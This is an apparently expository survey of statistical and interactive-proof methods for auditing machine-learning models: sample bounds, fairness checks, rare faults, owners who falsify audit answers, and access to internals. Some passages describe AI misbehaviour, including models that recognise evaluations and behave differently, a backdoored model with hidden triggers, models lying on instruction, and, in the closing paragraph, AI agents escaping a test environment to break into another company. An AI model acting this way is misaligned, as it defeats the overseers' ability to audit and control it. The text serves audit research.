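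Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, describe this protocol as a baseline and prove that no other can improve either query count by more than a constant factor. The argument for the verifier's bound resembles Fischer's for testers. Changing f on a random fraction of inputs, of order g, can make an acceptable claim unacceptable. A dishonest prover can still answer as if f were unchanged, and the verifier notices only if it queries one of the changed inputs. The verifier and the honest prover together must also make on the order of 1/g² queries, because otherwise a tester could play both roles and estimate the share with fewer queries than sampling noise allows.

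An honest prover will occasionally fail because the sample is unrepresentative. Couteau and colleagues show that, unless the claimed share is close to 0 or 1, the two parties can avoid this only if they read a constant fraction of the table between them.

Their own protocols also reduce the communication. In one of them, the prover states the total number of ones in the sample, then the totals for its two halves. The verifier picks a half at random, and they continue splitting until one input remains, on which the verifier queries f. At every step, the totals for the two halves must add up to the total stated for the whole, so any excess in that total must reappear in the halves. If the prover overstates the sample's total by 1% of the sample size, the verifier finds a wrong value or totals that don't add up with probability at least 1%. Repeating the protocol about 1/g times takes on the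 order of 1/g bits, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/g².

### Auditing a model with its owner's help

Couteau and colleagues designed these protocols for machine-learning models. The function f(x) is 1 if the model's output on x meets some criterion, such as being correct or harmful. Evaluating f may require a human judge, so it can take far more work than drawing an input. The inputs follow a distribution that neither party knows, and the work required depends on how the auditor can sample from it.

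If the inputs come from a real population, such as recorded conversations with a chatbot, the auditor must collect about 1/g² of them itself, though it evaluates f on only about 1/g. No prover can reduce the number of samples. Suppose f returns one bit of the input, which is 1 for either 50% or 54% of the population. The owner can behave exactly as it would if the share were 50%, so the auditor can detect a true share of 54% only from fresh samples. Claims close to 0% or 100% need fewer samples, and about 1/g are enough to check that f is never 1. Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, prove similar limits for many other problems. For example, in most tasks where quantum memory matters, a quantum computer with little memory gains nothing from exchanging ordinary messages with an untrusted prover.

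The auditor can avoid this if a public program generates the inputs from random strings. The value of f on a generated input is then an ordinary function of the string, and both parties can query that function at any string. The table gives the numbers for g = 0.02, without constant factors.

| | Auditor alone, real data | With the owner, real data | With the owner, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
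| Inputs the auditor draws | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Outputs the auditor evaluates | 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| Outputs the owner evaluates | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With generated data, many auditors can also share one sample. A lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model can determine the random strings, so that nobody can choose favourable ones. The owner evaluates the model on them once, and each auditor makes its own secret checks. The bound of Couteau and colleagues gives a sample size of about 73,800 inputs for one criterion at g = 0.02, and only about 133,700 for 20 criteria.

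The result then describes the generated inputs, not the real ones. If the two distributions differ by at most tau in total variation distance, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than tau, then the share also differs by at most tau. The protocols don't check tau, and rates within small groups are especially sensitive to it. If a group makes up 5% of the generated data and tau is 1%, the bound allows the rate within that group to be off by up to 50 percentage points.

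### Judges who disagree

Two people who follow the same instructions may still disagree about whether an output is harmful. If they disagree on 0.5% of outputs, an auditor that makes 299 checks and tolerates no mismatch will reject an honest owner 78% of the time.

Couteau and colleagues let the auditor count mismatches instead. With yes-or-no judgements and g = 0.02, the mismatch rate is about 0.5% if the owner is honest and at least 1.5% if the claim is too far off, apart from sampling noise. The auditor accepts if the observed rate is at most 1%. Because the auditor must now tell two rates apart, it needs about 200 evaluations instead of 50, and the owner needs 10,000 instead of 2,500, again ignoring constant factors.

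In general, the gap g must exceed twice the average disagreement. If the judges disagree on 5% of outputs, the protocol offers no guarantee for gaps of ten percentage points or less. It certifies the share according to the owner's judges, and it assumes that the limit on disagreement holds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use interactive proofs of proximity for the related purpose of checking long computations that query an outside source. Their proofs still work if a small fraction of the source's answers are wrong.

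### Which criteria reduce to shares

Many common measures of a model are shares, such as accuracy and the rate of harmful outputs, or simple combinations of shares. An average rating on a fixed scale becomes a share if we pair each input with a random threshold and count how often the rating reaches it.

Group fairness criteria compare rates measured within each group. Statistical parity, for example, compares how often a model gives a positive result to members of two groups. Each rate is a ratio of two shares, so the auditor checks four shares for the two groups. Equalised odds requires the same comparison separately for people whose correct label is positive and people whose correct label is negative, so the auditor checks eight. A model is calibrated at a score of 70% if 70% of the cases with that score turn out positive, and to test this the auditor checks two shares.

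Rates in rare groups take many evaluations to check. If a group makes up 1% of inputs, an error of two percentage points in its rate is an error of only 0.0002 in the share of all inputs. With this gap, the evaluation counts given by the protocol's formulas rise from 50 and 2,500 to 5,000 and 25 million. A generator that produces members of the group directly avoids this increase.

### Is the model nearly the best of its kind?

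An error rate of 15% may be excellent or poor, depending on what other models could achieve on the same data. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, to check which is the case. The prover proposes a model h, and the verifier should accept it only if its error rate is at most epsilon above that of the best model in some class.

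If the best model in the class is known to make no errors, the verifier only needs to test h on a modest sample, however complicated the class is. Otherwise it also needs evidence that no model in the class does much better than h. For example, suppose the class consists of functions that are 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. Suppose also that 15% of the data are inputs below 0.4 with the label 1, and another 15% are inputs above 0.6 with the label 0. A function that gets any of the low inputs right has its threshold below 0.4, so it gets all of the high ones wrong. Every function in the class is therefore wrong on at least 15% of the data. The prover only has to name the two ranges, and the verifier can check both percentages with a constant number of samples.

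For functions made of d such thresholds side by side, the prover names d pairs of ranges. The verifier can check them all together with about √d samples, whereas learning takes about d. At d = 10,000, checking takes 100 samples and learning takes 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is weaker here, since the model's error may be up to twice the best possible plus epsilon. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show that learning to this lower standard, or estimating the best error without a prover, still takes about d samples.

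A prover can also help a verifier that can't choose its inputs. Noisy linear functions seem hard to learn from random examples alone, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds their large Fourier coefficients with queries. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier runs this algorithm and asks the prover for the function's values at the queried inputs. It chooses the queries so that its own labelled examples already give it some of the answers, and the prover can't tell which ones.

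Such savings are not always possible. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which verifying a model takes as many samples as learning one, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Two provers who contradict each other

The verifier needs even fewer queries if it can consult two rival provers and at least one of them is honest. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) study how to choose the better of two models when finding the right answer for a single input may take an expensive laboratory experiment. The verifier sends both provers the same sample and asks for the models' outputs and the right answers. If the provers agree, all the values are correct, because at least one prover is honest. If they disagree, the verifier checks one disputed value itself, which is the only query it ever needs, and then trusts the prover that was right about it.

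A more elaborate protocol can compare models that almost never fail. If one model errs on one input in a billion and the other on two, an ordinary sample will probably contain no errors. Canetti and colleagues show how the provers can help the verifier draw random inputs on which the two models differ, in a way the verifier can check. The verifier still looks up the right answer for only one input, and the model it picks has an error rate within a factor of 1 + epsilon of the better one's. With a single prover, it would need the right answers for almost all inputs. However, the honest prover may need exponential time, and Canetti and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, no general protocol of this kind can avoid that.

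### What the prover must not be able to change

All these protocols assume that the prover's answers and the verifier's queries concern the same fixed function. An owner who can alter the model after seeing the sample could train it on those inputs, and the spot checks would find nothing wrong. Couteau and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and any later change to the model requires a new audit. Written proofs raise a similar problem, because a prover who answers questions about a proof online could change it between answers. Ergün and colleagues suggest leaving the proof with a trusted third party, or using a cryptographic commitment, which a prover with limited computing power can't alter undetected.

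The verifier must also be able to check the claim statistically. It can check a claim about the share of random small changes to an input that alter a model's output, but not a claim that no small change ever alters it. If a model fails on one input in a billion, it is true that the model fails on at most 0.1% of inputs, so an owner who knows which inputs fail can pass the audit without making a false report.

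## Auditing AI models by queries

Outside auditors often have only query access to an AI model. How many queries they need depends on what they want to know.

Some audits estimate a rate over a known population, such as the share of loan applications that a model approves. The number of queries they need depends on the accuracy required, not on how complicated the model is. Other audits check a structural property, meaning a rule that connects the answers to different inputs. For example, a lender might promise that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, or that its model ignores the applicant's sex. Depending on the rule, checking it can take a few hundred queries or more than anyone could make. Audits may also look for a rare or hidden behaviour, which takes a number of queries inversely proportional to how often the behaviour occurs.

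| Kind of question | Example | Queries for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | What share of applications does the model approve, to within two percentage points? | 4,600 |
| Difference between two rates | How far apart are the approval rates of two groups, to within two percentage points? | 18,400 |
| Structural property | Does changing one named attribute alter at least 1% of decisions? | 598 |
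| Rare behaviour | Does the model fail on at least one input in 1,000? | 3,000 |
| Rare behaviour | Does the model fail on at least one input in a billion? | 3 billion |

### One input in a billion

Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a billion and correctly on all others. An auditor who draws random inputs needs about three billion of them to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. At 1,000 queries a second this takes 35 days, and somebody has to judge every answer. A million queries have only a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. But if users send the model a billion inputs a day from the same distribution, it will misbehave about once a day.

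Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that adaptive queries do not help in the worst case. The proof uses a k-wise independent function to place the faulty inputs, where k is the number of queries. Each new query finds a faulty input with probability one in a billion, whatever the auditor has learned from earlier ones.

Real faults may be less scattered. If a model fails only on questions about one chemical, an auditor who suspects this can find the fault with a handful of queries about that chemical. The three billion figure applies to an auditor who does not know where to look.

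A fault that is rare in tests can also be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then driven in a snowy region. Suppose a model fails only on trigger inputs, which make up one in a billion test inputs but 10% of the inputs in use. A million random test queries would almost certainly get the same answers from this model as from a faultless one. By Srivastava's bound, any estimate of the failure rate in use must then be wrong by at least 2.5 percentage points on average for one of the two models. With inputs drawn from actual use, 29 queries would reveal the fault with 95% probability.

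Triggers scattered at random make up, on average, the same share of inputs in use as in tests. For the shares to differ, someone has to know where the triggers are. Srivastava uses a cryptographic trapdoor to construct a model for which every input in use is a trigger, yet no efficient auditor can find one.

### Where the definitions fit loosely

A function in property testing returns the same value every time, but a language model usually picks its words at random. This matters little for estimating average rates, since the auditor can average over the model's randomness as well as over inputs, but it does affect tests that compare answers. Suppose a model approves every application with probability 95%, whatever the applicant's sex. Two answers to the same application then differ 9.5% of the time, so about 28 of 299 pairs will differ even though sex plays no role. Because a single difference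 no longer proves that sex affects the decision, the auditor has to compare rates, which takes more queries. Asking each question once can also miss a fault. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, one query will probably show a refusal, but a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

There is also no natural uniform distribution over prompts, because almost all random strings of characters are gibberish. The auditor has to choose a distribution before a rate like "one input in a billion" has any meaning.

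The most serious mismatch between property testing and model auditing is that a tester needs an exactly defined set of functions, and nobody has defined which functions are safe. An auditor can test a substitute property, such as judges marking at most one answer in 10,000 as harmful, but the result applies only to that substitute.

Fairness has several definitions, and a model can satisfy one while failing another. Statistical parity compares rates of positive answers across groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which studies language models under a limited query budget, instead compares how well the model ranks people within each group. It measures this by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A lender that approves half of each group satisfies statistical parity, even if its scores rank applicants perfectly in one group (an AUC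 of 1) and at random in the other (an AUC of 0.5).

### Fairness across many groups

With more groups, the auditor has more rates to estimate and more pairs to compare. Measuring all six gaps among four groups to within two percentage points takes about 54,800 queries. In general, directly estimating the gaps among k groups to within epsilon takes on the order of k/epsilon² queries, up to logarithmic factors. An auditor can also reconstruct the model first and then measure its gaps, but the number of queries grows with the model's complexity, and the auditor gets a copy of a model the owner may want to keep secret.

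*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a third method. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the differences between the model's answers. For two groups and a yes-or-no model, the reply is +1, 0 or −1. The auditor keeps a list of candidate functions for predicting these differences, queries only combinations of people on which the remaining candidates disagree, and removes those that a reply contradicts. Once the auditor has a good enough candidate, it can compute the gaps between groups using people it never submitted to the model.

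This takes at most on the order of D/epsilon queries, where D measures the complexity of the candidate class. With two groups and epsilon = 2%, it takes fewer queries than direct estimation only if D is below about 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The method also assumes that the auditor knows a class containing the right comparison function, so it is better suited to simple scoring rules than to large neural networks. But unlike an overall estimate, it shows where a gap arises. On COMPAS, a data set used to study predictions of reoffending, the gap between racial groups varied with the number of earlier arrests.

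All these results describe the model at the time of the audit, but owners often update their models. In January 2026, Ajarra and Basu's *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* considered an owner who announces a class of possible replacements. The auditor must find a model in that class with the same statistical parity gap as the current one or, in a stricter version, find every such model.

The first task needs on the order of the class's "SP dimension" divided by epsilon² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The SP dimension is a variant of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label three points in all eight ways, so their VC dimension is 3. But if two of the points belong to one group and the third to another, the eight labellings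 produce only five different gaps between the groups, so the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. The SP dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, so finding a replacement with the right gap needs no more information than learning does.

Ajarra and Basu also prove that classes with infinite VC dimension are not auditable in this sense. This limit applies only to the search for replacements. An auditor can still estimate the current model's gap directly, however complex the model is, and can repeat the estimate after each update. In Ajarra and Basu's experiments with 1,000 samples, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on a data set of student grades.

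### A blinded test with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured how well a query-only audit finds faults that someone planted. They trained eight models, including logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks, on data from the International Stroke Trial. Each model predicted a patient's outcome from 25 inputs such as age and blood pressure. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each, with one flaw per copy:

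- a predicted risk that was too low for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients;
- an established risk factor whose effect pointed the wrong way;
- a sudden step in risk at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

These were large flaws. In the subgroups, for example, a risk of 50% became 27%.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which could only run calculations and request predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed, and a program judged its reports by rules fixed in advance. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. Because the three runs on a model always agreed, the evidence amounts to 24 cases rather than 72, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

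The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. In 21 of 24 runs on clean models, the auditor reported at least one problem. Of the 1,089 reports the program could check, 60% failed. Most of these described something real but small, usually a tiny step in a model built from decision trees, which normally predict in steps. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. This auditor therefore lacks the guarantee of a one-sided tester. But its reports are specific enough for anyone with query access to check, and in 68 of the 69 successful runs it listed the planted flaw first.

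A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The language model had the advantage of needing no search procedure or list of known risk factors. However, its instructions named the same three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well it finds kinds it hasn't been told about. The planted subgroups were also common enough that a random sample of 49 patients would have a 95% chance of including someone from even the smallest. The result is therefore good evidence about large, simple flaws but weak evidence about rare ones.

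An accurate description of a model can also repeat the model's mistakes. Of the 601 unexpected relationships the auditor listed in the clean models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs.

### Answers given only to the auditor

So far, the auditor and the users have been querying the same fixed function. If the owner can recognise audit queries and answer them differently, the auditor measures a function that users never encounter. Making more queries then gives a more precise estimate of that function but doesn't correct the error.

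*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching for scams in Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

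A model's owner may be able to pass a fairness audit by falsifying very few answers. Suppose an auditor makes 400 queries, 200 for each of two groups, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. One percent of 200 is two, so the owner can pass by changing two answers.

The auditor can try to catch false answers by including queries whose true answers it already knows, for example from asking them through the public service as an ordinary user. But if only two of 400 answers are false, five such checks will probably miss both. Even if the owner has just a 20% chance of recognising each check, the five checks together catch a false answer only 2% of the time.

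In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a defence that hides the audit among other queries. The owner must first answer, say, 2,000 queries and commit to the answers. The auditor then reads 400 of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. Each look-up takes about a millisecond in a table of a million yes-or-no answers. Because the owner doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will read, it can't adjust only those. To pass reliably, it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000, with a margin in case the auditor's sample is unfavourable.

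By their formula, 220 false answers are enough in this example for the owner to pass with 95% probability. That is 11% of the answers instead of 0.5%, and the five checks would catch it 37% of the time. But the formula gives a sufficient number, and fewer false answers may be enough. An owner who accepts at best an even chance of passing needs to change only about ten answers, or 0.5% again.

Godinot and colleagues apply the same formulas to three real data sets and find that hiding the audit often roughly doubles the probability of detection. For race in COMPAS, with 20 known answers, the probability rises from 37% to 60%. In a hate speech data set where the smaller group makes up 8% of cases, it rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%, even with 50 known answers. The defence also depends on the larger set representing what users ask, since the owner can see the whole set and may answer other queries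 differently.

To handle false answers, Ajarra and Basu's auditor replaces each planned query with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. If the owner falsifies each answer with probability 40% and similar queries always have the same true answer, their formula requires 530 repetitions for each of 1,000 planned queries. In an experiment on COMPAS, this level of corruption raised the error in the estimated gap from 0.019 to 0.021, compared with a rise from 0 to 0.074 for an auditor that reconstructs the model. The guarantee holds only if the owner is more likely than not to answer each query truthfully, so it doesn't cover an owner who always lies about one type of applicant, however rare that type is.

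The model may also behave differently during an audit without any intervention by its owner. Srivastava cites evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. Hiding which of 2,000 queries count doesn't help if all 2,000 look like tests. The auditor would need inputs that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### Access to internals

Whether auditors should also see inside a model is disputed, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reviews both positions. Stephen Casper and colleagues have argued that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which a team with a language model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, but a team with only query access did not. Because the successful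 team had both the weights and the training data, the game doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access to a model in three auditing tasks, using a small neural network as the auditor in each. They varied the auditor's size, how many queries it could use, and how much of the audited model it could see.

The first task was to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups, for 1,650 small classifiers. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, since the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs. The auditors had trained on more than 1,000 similar classifiers with known gaps, so the results may not carry over to an unfamiliar model.

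The second task was to detect false answers. The owner sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by AUC, here the probability that an auditor rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. With only the yes-or-no output, the AUC stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the auditor had, which is no better than guessing. Access to the raw score and all hidden layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average. The internals here always belonged to the substituted input. An owner who also fabricated internals to match the claimed input would be harder to catch.

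In the third task, the auditor had to recognise when one of four open language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, was lying on instruction. Without access to any hidden layers, the auditor reached an AUC of 0.90 using 3,000 transcripts. With access to one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on, with an average AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. For one of these new kinds, seeing more of the model made them worse.

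Liu and Yang also found little benefit from access to a model's weights. Their auditor's descriptions of two neural networks explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it could read the weights, and 94.7% when it could only make queries.

None of these experiments tested the case where access to the model's internals should matter most, a behaviour so rare that queries never trigger it. Srivastava proves that an auditor with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state, can estimate the failure rate in use even if the triggers almost never appear in tests. If the probe recognises both triggers and ordinary inputs correctly 90% of the time, about 61,700 samples are enough for an accuracy of five percentage points with 95% confidence. But the theorem also assumes that this auditor has a sample of inputs from actual use, which the query-only auditor lacked.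 An auditor who can query the model on such inputs and judge its answers needs only 738 inputs for the same accuracy, without a probe.

In practice, auditors may not even get query access. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.
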